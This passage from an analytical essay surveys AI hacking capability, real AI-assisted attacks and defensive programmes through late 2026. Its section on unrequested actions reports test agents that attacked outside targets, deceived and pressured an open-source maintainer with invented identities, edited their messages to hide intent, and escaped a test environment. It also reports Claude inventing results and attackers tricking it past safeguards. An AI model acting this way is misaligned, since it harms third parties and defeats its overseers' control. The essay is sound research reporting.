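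Real models seem to have reached that level at finding flaws about nine months earlier than in the scenario, if Mozilla's comparison of Mythos Preview with elite researchers is right. Nobody has compared models with elite humans at carrying out whole attacks, so it is unclear whether real models are ahead of the scenario or behind it on that skill. *AI 2027* also describes an intelligence explosion later in 2027, and its success in forecasting hacking ability is only modest evidence for that part.

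AISI's specialists also underestimated the pace, even though they could test models before public release. Their November 2025 estimate of the doubling time held for only three months. Extrapolating a trend was more accurate than assuming little would change, but the forecasts were still too low.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI published a policy in December 2023, its Preparedness Framework, that sets danger levels in advance and says what precautions each one requires. "Critical" is the highest level. A model reaches it for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

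- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below "Critical", in February 2026. On 6 August, based on tests from the previous few days, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It told the public the next day and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating, the first "Critical" one, on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and to GPT-6.2 Sol, which is from its cheaper line of models,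 according to company safety documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

OpenAI's evidence for the September rating included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In May, Mythos Preview had exploited 18 of 41 flaws there to run its own code. Astra's training data may have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In expert-led tests, it also built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

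These results are impressive, but the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many". The second condition has better outside support from Zero Energy, whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Irregular's more sceptical verdict on GPT-6 Astra may partly reflect a different idea of "hardened", which neither company's announcement defines.

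There was some warning. The category had existed for nearly three years before any model reached it, and a model had reached the level below it about seven months earlier. The date still came as a surprise. OpenAI went from its first public notice to a confirmed rating in 25 days, which is less time than a typical organisation takes to install a security fix.

OpenAI used the delay to strengthen Astra's safeguards. When it tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders have somewhat longer than 25 days to prepare, because the public can't freely use the model's full ability. They have until an equally capable model without effective safeguards arrives. On Lyptus's measure, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 5.7 months, or one doubling. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance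 of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

The ratings also bear on Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might gain the hacking superpower during an intelligence explosion. OpenAI rates a model's ability to improve AI on a separate scale, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the "High" level on that scale. GPT-6 Astra therefore reached "Critical", the top level for hacking, while still below "High" for self-improvement, as did GPT-6.2 Sol. The scales aren't directly comparable, and "Critical" is far below Bostrom's superpower. But an AI can evidently become very good at hacking before it can redesign itself.

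### Does hacking skill come from coding skill?

One explanation for the pace is that AI hacking ability can improve without anyone training for it. A model that gets better at reading, writing and debugging software should also get better at hacking it. *AI 2027* made this argument about its fictional model, whose training in coding and web browsing also makes it a good hacker. According to gentic.news, AISI has similarly warned that hacking ability is emerging from general improvements in AI.

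The evidence for this is fairly good. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro both learned to build exploits largely without being trained specifically to do so. Before Mythos Preview, the doubling times for software tasks and hacking tasks were close, at 4.2 and 4.7 months. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be "Critical", it reported that the same few days of tests had shown significant advances in both coding and hacking.

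Coding skill doesn't explain all hacking ability, though. Astra was no better than its predecessor at evasion, which depends on knowing what defenders watch for. Deliberate training in hacking also still seems to help. In *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced a model it had trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The company called it "a major leap", but a product announcement is weak evidence of how large the gain was.

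If AI hacking ability mostly follows coding ability, it will keep growing, because AI developers compete to sell models that program better. Progress in ordinary software work would also give early warning of progress in hacking. That warning would have been too weak in April 2026, when Mythos Preview hardly changed the software trend but far exceeded the hacking trend.

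## What have AI systems done in real attacks?

The first criminals and spies known to use language models used them as assistants. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the documented misuse before 2025 consisted of better phishing messages, faster malware development, translation and research on targets. None of this required the model to break into a computer system. A fluent phishing email might get an attacker a password, but a person then had to log in and carry out the rest of the attack.

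In June 2025 Anthropic identified a case it called "vibe hacking", in which an attacker used its model Claude during break-ins. The attacker already had access to the victims' networks, and people directed the work throughout. Three months later, Anthropic found a group that had left most of the work to Claude.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software split each attack into small jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. The operators deceived Claude about what the jobs were for. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only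 a handful of successful break-ins.

Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

That percentage depends on how one measures work. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5% of the work, but they still made most of the important decisions. These figures don't show whether Claude could have run the campaign without human operators.

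Claude probably couldn't have done so reliably, because it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake in the university test that year. Claude's operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These checks may have helped Claude get further than it would have alone. The operators also had about 30 targets and needed only a few of them to be weak.

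Outside researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names Dan Tentler among those who doubted how much of the work AI did. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could have used to look for the same intruders. It inferred that Claude was acting independently partly from the speed of the requests, which at times reached several operations a second. That is too fast for a person typing but not for an ordinary script, so speed is weak evidence that the model was making the decisions.

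Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it argued in the same document that defenders need Claude. But it admitted that the attackers had got past its safeguards for a while, that few of the attacks worked and that Claude made things up. The campaign very probably happened roughly as Anthropic described it, but nobody outside the company can check the 80 to 90% figure.

Woodward and Rogoyski say that independent analysts thought the tools were unsophisticated and mostly free to download. The amount of work that a few people could coordinate was new. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI had reduced the human labour needed for hacking than that AI had become more skilful at it.

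### Ordinary uses were still the most common

Mandiant wrote in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that attackers had moved in 2025 from experimenting with AI to "full operationalization". Other evidence suggests a less dramatic change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular review of how attackers use AI, found in February that attackers had become more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The May edition reported that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

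Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make malware and other attack tools. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill.

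Some malware now uses an AI model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of what is on the screen to one of Google's smaller, cheaper Gemini models, then taps where the model's response indicates. This kind of attack therefore doesn't depend on the most capable AI. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

### A zero-day exploit with no known victims

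In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals were planning to attack many victims at once. Their exploit bypassed the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. It worked only for someone who already had a valid password.

Google inferred from the program's style that AI had helped to write it. The code had textbook formatting, long tutorial-style explanations, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the program.

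The kind of flaw somewhat supports Google's view. The tool's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check. Fuzzers tend to miss flaws like this, but a model that reads code can notice the contradiction. CyberGym doesn't include such flaws, so criminals may already benefit from an AI skill that it doesn't measure.

It is unclear whether the exploit harmed anyone. Google thought its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the planned attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with their plans.

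### From security fix to exploit, without a person

Attackers have had clearer success with flaws that are already public. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. A campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began four days after the disclosure. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, believes the people behind it used language models to build their exploits. In one victim's network, the intruder gained top-level administrative control within minutes.

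In November, Google reported an attacker who had fully automated this process. Its researchers found a program called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, on a server the attacker had left exposed to the internet. When the makers of popular web applications announced a security fix, the program looked for the flaw behind it, wrote an exploit and launched it. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google had never before seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, according to Riley, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

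The operator seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it had ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked systems too, so the stolen data doesn't prove that exploit_agent worked. A note in exploit_agent's settings, written in Russian, described it as a pilot.

Other attackers have used agents designed for penetration tests. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. According to Riley, an intruder used another, CAIRN, against the American aerospace sector. Markovic reports that these agents can exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something doesn't work, but leave a lot of evidence behind. Google's researchers described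 them as trading "stealth for velocity". This is consistent with the test results, in which models improved much less at evasion than at other kinds of hacking.

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including a campaign in Taiwan. In another, an attacker that Tenable calls JADEPUFFER broke in through software for building AI workflows, then extorted money over a database. Tenable describes JADEPUFFER as the first documented "agentic threat actor". Google's statement in September suggests that Google either didn't know about this case or didn't consider it fully autonomous. Tenable's count includes both attacks that people ordered and cases where AI agents got out of their test environments, so it is a poor measure of either.

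Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a workshop in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, and break-ins by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the advantage in skill that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The undergraduates are a good example, but these cases can't show how common such people are. Anthropic said the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

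Counts of exploited zero-days are less selective. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) gives Google's totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, with no visible effect of AI. Google then counted 22 in August 2026 alone, compared with an average of about 8 a month in 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase that large, but the count doesn't show how many of the 22 attackers used AI. AI may have helped some of them, and defenders with better tools may also have noticed attacks they would once have missed.

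### Actions that nobody requested

A person who wanted to break in was behind each of these attacks. Omohundro and others were more worried about an AI that would break into computers to further some other goal. AI agents did roughly this during security tests in the summer of 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report*, the most detailed account, describes a test in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. They found that in 10 of the attempts, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

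In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI tools, to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

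The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone being careful, with no technical barrier that would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These aren't general rates of misbehaviour, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and one long-running effort produced most of the actions.

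The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. But agents sometimes did the same thing when their instructions were correct, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI couldn't establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

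AISI also mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the OpenAI incident, which the company disclosed in July. Several of its most capable models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. In August, Meta said that its AI had also hacked another company.

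The models in the OpenAI case apparently got further with a new flaw than the criminals in Google's May report are known to have. So the first AI-discovered zero-day used in a real break-in may have come from a safety test that went wrong.

Many news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts the blame from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models were told to find complicated routes through a computer system and did so, and nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries. They may be right about the blame, but what they describe is close to what Omohundro feared. His chess robot also does what its designers told it to do, and breaks into computers only because that helps it carry out the task.

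These agents were still very different from the chess robot. Their task was already to hack something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step for them than hacking would be for a program asked only to play chess. AISI found that none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Its account also doesn't mention any agent trying to copy itself, which Omohundro had expected the robot to do. The incidents are good evidence that a capable agent may target people outside its task when the task is difficult, but much weaker evidence that an agent with a harmless task would start hacking.

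### Why has there been less harm than the tests suggest?

Real attackers have used each new ability well after researchers first demonstrated it:

| Ability | First shown in a test or trial | First reported in attackers' hands | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known web flaws without human help | April 2024 | November 2026 | about 2½ years |
| Finding a zero-day in widely used software | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months |
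| Completing a long attack on a network alone | April 2026 | no clear case by early December 2026 | about 8 months so far |

The first two delays are only upper limits, because attackers may have used the abilities earlier without anyone noticing. But Google's newest example involves known flaws in web applications, which GPT-4 could already exploit in 2024 when given a description of them. Nobody has reported criminals using AI with abilities close to those GPT-6.2 Astra showed on AISI's hardest range.

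Safeguards may be part of the reason. The public can't use the best models' full hacking ability, so many attackers may have to use weaker ones. If so, harm should rise sharply soon after somebody releases a strong model that anyone can download. The 22 zero-day exploits in August came just after Moonshot's planned release date for Kimi K3, but one month of data isn't enough to separate K3's effect from everything else that changed that summer. Safeguards also don't stop everybody. Google found a trade in anonymous access to leading commercial models, and exploit_agent was connected to several of the most advanced models as well as to models running locally.

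Attacks may also fail because defenders detect them. If so, attempts should be rising much faster than successful break-ins. The 2025 campaign, with about 30 targets and a handful of successes, fits this explanation, and so do the noisy agents of 2026. Testing it properly would require data on failed attacks, which victims rarely publish. Researchers could then compare how well AI agents do against similar organisations with and without staff who watch for intruders around the clock. If the agents did equally well against both, detection couldn't explain much of the gap.

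Many attackers may have little reason to change their methods. They can already get in with stolen passwords and old flaws, and according to Riley, Google thinks they may find it more efficient to point AI at known flaws than to hunt for zero-days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. If attackers who have strong models without effective limits still ask mostly for phishing messages and exploits for old flaws, their habits are limiting harm more than the safeguards are. The operator of exploit_agent had advanced models and aimed them at known flaws, which supports this explanation, though it is only one case.

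The tests may also overstate what a typical attacker could do. AISI's testers know how to set up an agent, can pay for long runs and start the agent inside the network. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes specifying the assumed attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before a test. Researchers could give the same model to novices, people as skilled as ordinary criminals, and experts, and see who can complete an attack. If only the experts succeeded, a shortage of skilled operators would explain much of the gap between test results and real attacks.

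The harm may be greater than anyone has reported. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and no AI company can see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Victims often can't tell whether a person or an agent broke in. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and more careful operators may be running similar programs unnoticed. In its review of zero-days exploited in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that its count might be incomplete.

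Attacks also take time to be discovered. Mandiant put the median time to discover espionage at 122 days in 2025. If that still holds, half of the espionage operations that began on 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating, will go undiscovered until at least January 2027.

Investigators could estimate how much they are missing by checking a random sample of break-ins, including unremarkable ones, for signs of AI. They could also apply Geer's frog-counting method to different companies' lists of AI-run attacks. That estimate would be rough, because Google sees misuse of Gemini and Anthropic sees misuse of Claude, so their lists would hardly overlap even if the companies had missed very little.

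## Have defenders kept up?

The early writers mostly assumed that defenders would still be people, working about as well as they did at the time. That was wrong about finding flaws, because defenders now search their own code with some of the strongest AI models, which they often got before the public did. It was much closer to right about what happens after a flaw is found. People still check most reports, approve the repairs and decide when to install them, and they haven't become dramatically faster at it.

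### Machines that repair software

DARPA followed its 2016 tournament for hacking machines with a contest focused on defence, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams scored points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and repairing them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The rules prohibited human help. This time the organisers planted the flaws in real open-source projects, which were written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest.

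Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025, where their systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*:

| | Semi-final, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
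| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They did less well on the 18 real flaws, for which they produced 11 patches. All 11 were for Java programs, and none were for the six flaws in C.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, meaning per successful submission. A submission could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed or a correct verdict on a bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that were patched. One team working alone would have spent less. Even $6,600 is well within the range that companies pay for a report of a flaw without a fix.

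The finalists then turned to real software for further prizes. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. They had much more trouble signing up the companies that run critical infrastructure. Theori, which came third, had signed up fewer than five. Some companies thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission to use it.

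### Giving defenders the strongest models first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 50 organisations whose software much of the world depends on, rather than putting the model on general sale. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix their flaws before other developers released similar models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

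OpenAI built a similar scheme. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for security specialists, and in June OpenAI expanded the programme under the name Daybreak. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks had judged over 500,000 fixed. OpenAI doesn't break these totals down by severity, so they can't be compared with Glasswing's.

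In August OpenAI split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to its general models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for hacking research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test using requests for help with advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while the specialised model in Red complied with 95%. Nearly all the danger from misuse therefore lies in Red. OpenAI checks users' identities and monitors what they do, and since September it has required individual users to log in with a physical security key. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic also merged Glasswing and another scheme into three levels of access in October.

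Defenders who rely on these schemes can suddenly lose access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning.

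### Where fixes get stuck

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Somebody has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers, who have to write, test and release a fix. Every user then has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, so the later steps now determine how quickly users are protected.

Confirming a flaw means reproducing it, judging how serious it is and checking that nobody has already reported it. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated as serious and found that 91% were real, though only 62% were serious. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude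 put 91.5% in the top two categories of severity and the maintainers put 51.3% there, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

Many open-source projects have very few people to fix flaws. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of widely used projects, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and it had yet to report another 827.

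Writing the patch is probably not the main cause of the delay. The machines in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes to write one. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they didn't have to rely on volunteers or follow a formal disclosure process.

Installing the fix can be the slowest step. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity magazine reported in October. Operators of industrial equipment often can't test a patch on their customised machines, and some can't install one at all.

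### How bad is the backlog?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security-data company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since it began and thinks it has mostly failed. Anthropic keeps a public register of the flaws it finds in open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows, according to Poireault:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the register | 7,349 |
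| of which: reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| duplicates | 1,654 |
| withdrawn | 419 |
| fixed | 217 |
| confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 in two months, while the number fixed had grown by 15.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair to Anthropic in one way, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Of the roughly 5,100 that Anthropic had reported to them, the register listed 4% as fixed. The register also seems to miss many fixes. In September it listed 202, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. By the end of November, Anthropic had counted 629 fixed out of 5,087, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

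That is better but still slow. If the 421 and the 629 come from the same count, maintainers fixed about 17 flaws a week during the autumn, and at that pace they would need about five years to fix the rest. The pace may well pick up, since Anthropic reported more than half of these flaws only after early September, but it would have to pick up a great deal to clear the backlog quickly.

The figures are hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in the summer that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That goes too far, since Mythos outperformed Opus 4.6 on the same thousand open-source projects, but he is right that outsiders need more than totals.

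Anthropic had too few reviewers, so in October it released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This moves the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he had yet to decide on the other nine. But earlier searches had left few real flaws in curl, so even a good searcher would raise mostly false alarms there.

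The Linux kernel may be doing better. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run in the autumn that confirmed 948 flaws, each of which could give an ordinary user more control of the machine than they should have. The run also produced a patch for each flaw, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers have been patching quickly. Many of them are paid to do this work, but most open-source projects can't pay their maintainers.

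### A fix also helps attackers

When developers release a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old, which often shows where the flaw was. The fix protects users who install it but leaves the rest worse off than before, because a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about is now public. The program that Google found in November, exploit_agent, used fixes to find flaws in this way.

A simple formula shows why this matters more when AI finds flaws in bulk. On average,

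known flaws open on a network = fixes released per month × months taken to install each one.

When defenders find more vulnerabilities, organisations that are slow to install the fixes can be less secure for a while. Suppose a company's suppliers release 50 security fixes a month and the company takes three months to install each. At any time, its network has about 150 holes that have been published but not yet fixed. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a large security supplier, contained over five times as many patches as usual. If all the company's suppliers released five times as many fixes, it would have about 750 open holes, and it would have to install each fix within 18 days to keep the number at 150. In May, the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations to prepare for fixes to decades of neglected problems.

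Keeping flaws secret isn't a safe alternative now that somebody else is likely to find them too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that many websites run on. The security company Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found the same problems. Over two months, OpenAI, the maintainers and several security companies worked on fixes and prepared protections before telling the public. This gave some protection to users who were slow to install the fixes, but nobody could organise such an effort for thousands of flaws.

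Software developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before whoever found it publishes it. Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the same flaws, but it gives less time to maintainers who have fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic has already sent them.

So far attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. Perhaps most were never much use to an attacker, or perhaps the people who needed the fixes installed them in time, but the count doesn't show which.

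### Will the flaws run out?

Optimists such as Mozilla's Bobby Holley expect the flaws to run out, and defenders have some advantages. They can see all their own source code, while attackers often can't, and they can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. One fix can also protect millions of users. Anthropic expects a dangerous period while people find flaws faster than they patch them, followed by a world with far less hacking.

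Whether the stock of flaws really shrinks depends on how fast developers add new ones. If they add *a* flaws a month and remove a fraction *c* of the existing ones, the number settles at

a / c.

If people add 10 flaws to a program each month and remove 2% of the existing ones, the program ends up with about 500. If AI raises the removal rate to 20%, the number falls to 50. But if AI also leads people to write three times as many flaws, the number settles at 150. The program is still much safer than it was, but it always has some flaws.

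AI may well raise *a*. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little or no coding skill now use AI to create software, which then ends up in companies and open-source projects. Attackers have also planted malicious code in public repositories, and AI agents that use it can spread it further. But developers can have a model check new code before they release it, which OpenAI's scanning tool is meant to do. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written code checked this way has more flaws than the code people used to write.

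For old equipment, *c* is close to zero however good the search is. Much industrial machinery is decades behind on security, and its makers may no longer exist. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to whatever people still do better than AI, such as attacks on physical equipment or attacks by insiders.

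The optimists seem likely to be right about browsers and large cloud services, whose owners can search the code for flaws and update it themselves within days. They are probably wrong about hospital scanners and water pumps, at least until somebody replaces them. Attackers who don't care whom they hit will move from browsers and cloud services to these older devices.

Defenders don't have to remove every flaw if they can catch intruders, and the models have improved least at evading detection. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces advice, written with the NCSC, on using AI to investigate threats and respond to them automatically. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a British programme to build agents for the same work. If the programme succeeds, its agents will monitor systems around the clock and be able to read every log, which none of the early writers seem to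 have pictured.

### Software with a proof

The sceptic who trusted in provably correct programs had a more radical answer, to write software without flaws. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers published a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C did what their specification required. The proof rules out the memory errors that many exploits depend on.

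The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. The proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, worked correctly. An AI that could write such proofs with little human work would make it practical to verify much more software. People would still have to decide what to prove, which is Saxe's objection. For example, a correct login page will still admit somebody with a stolen password. Verification will probably help most in small components that many systems share, such as encryption libraries. It won't protect machines already in use until somebody installs the new version.

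### How long do defenders have?

On 1 December 2026, after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and put much of the rest behind a login system or private network. They should patch what remains exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and watch it continuously. They should replace old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume intruders may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends using passkeys, testing backups and practising how to respond to attacks.

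It says it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and cautions that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

None of the advice is new, as the NCSC admits, but some of it is very demanding. A company that takes three months to install a fix would have to become about ninety times faster just to do it within a day. Disconnecting a system is much easier and also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which is probably why the NCSC puts it first.

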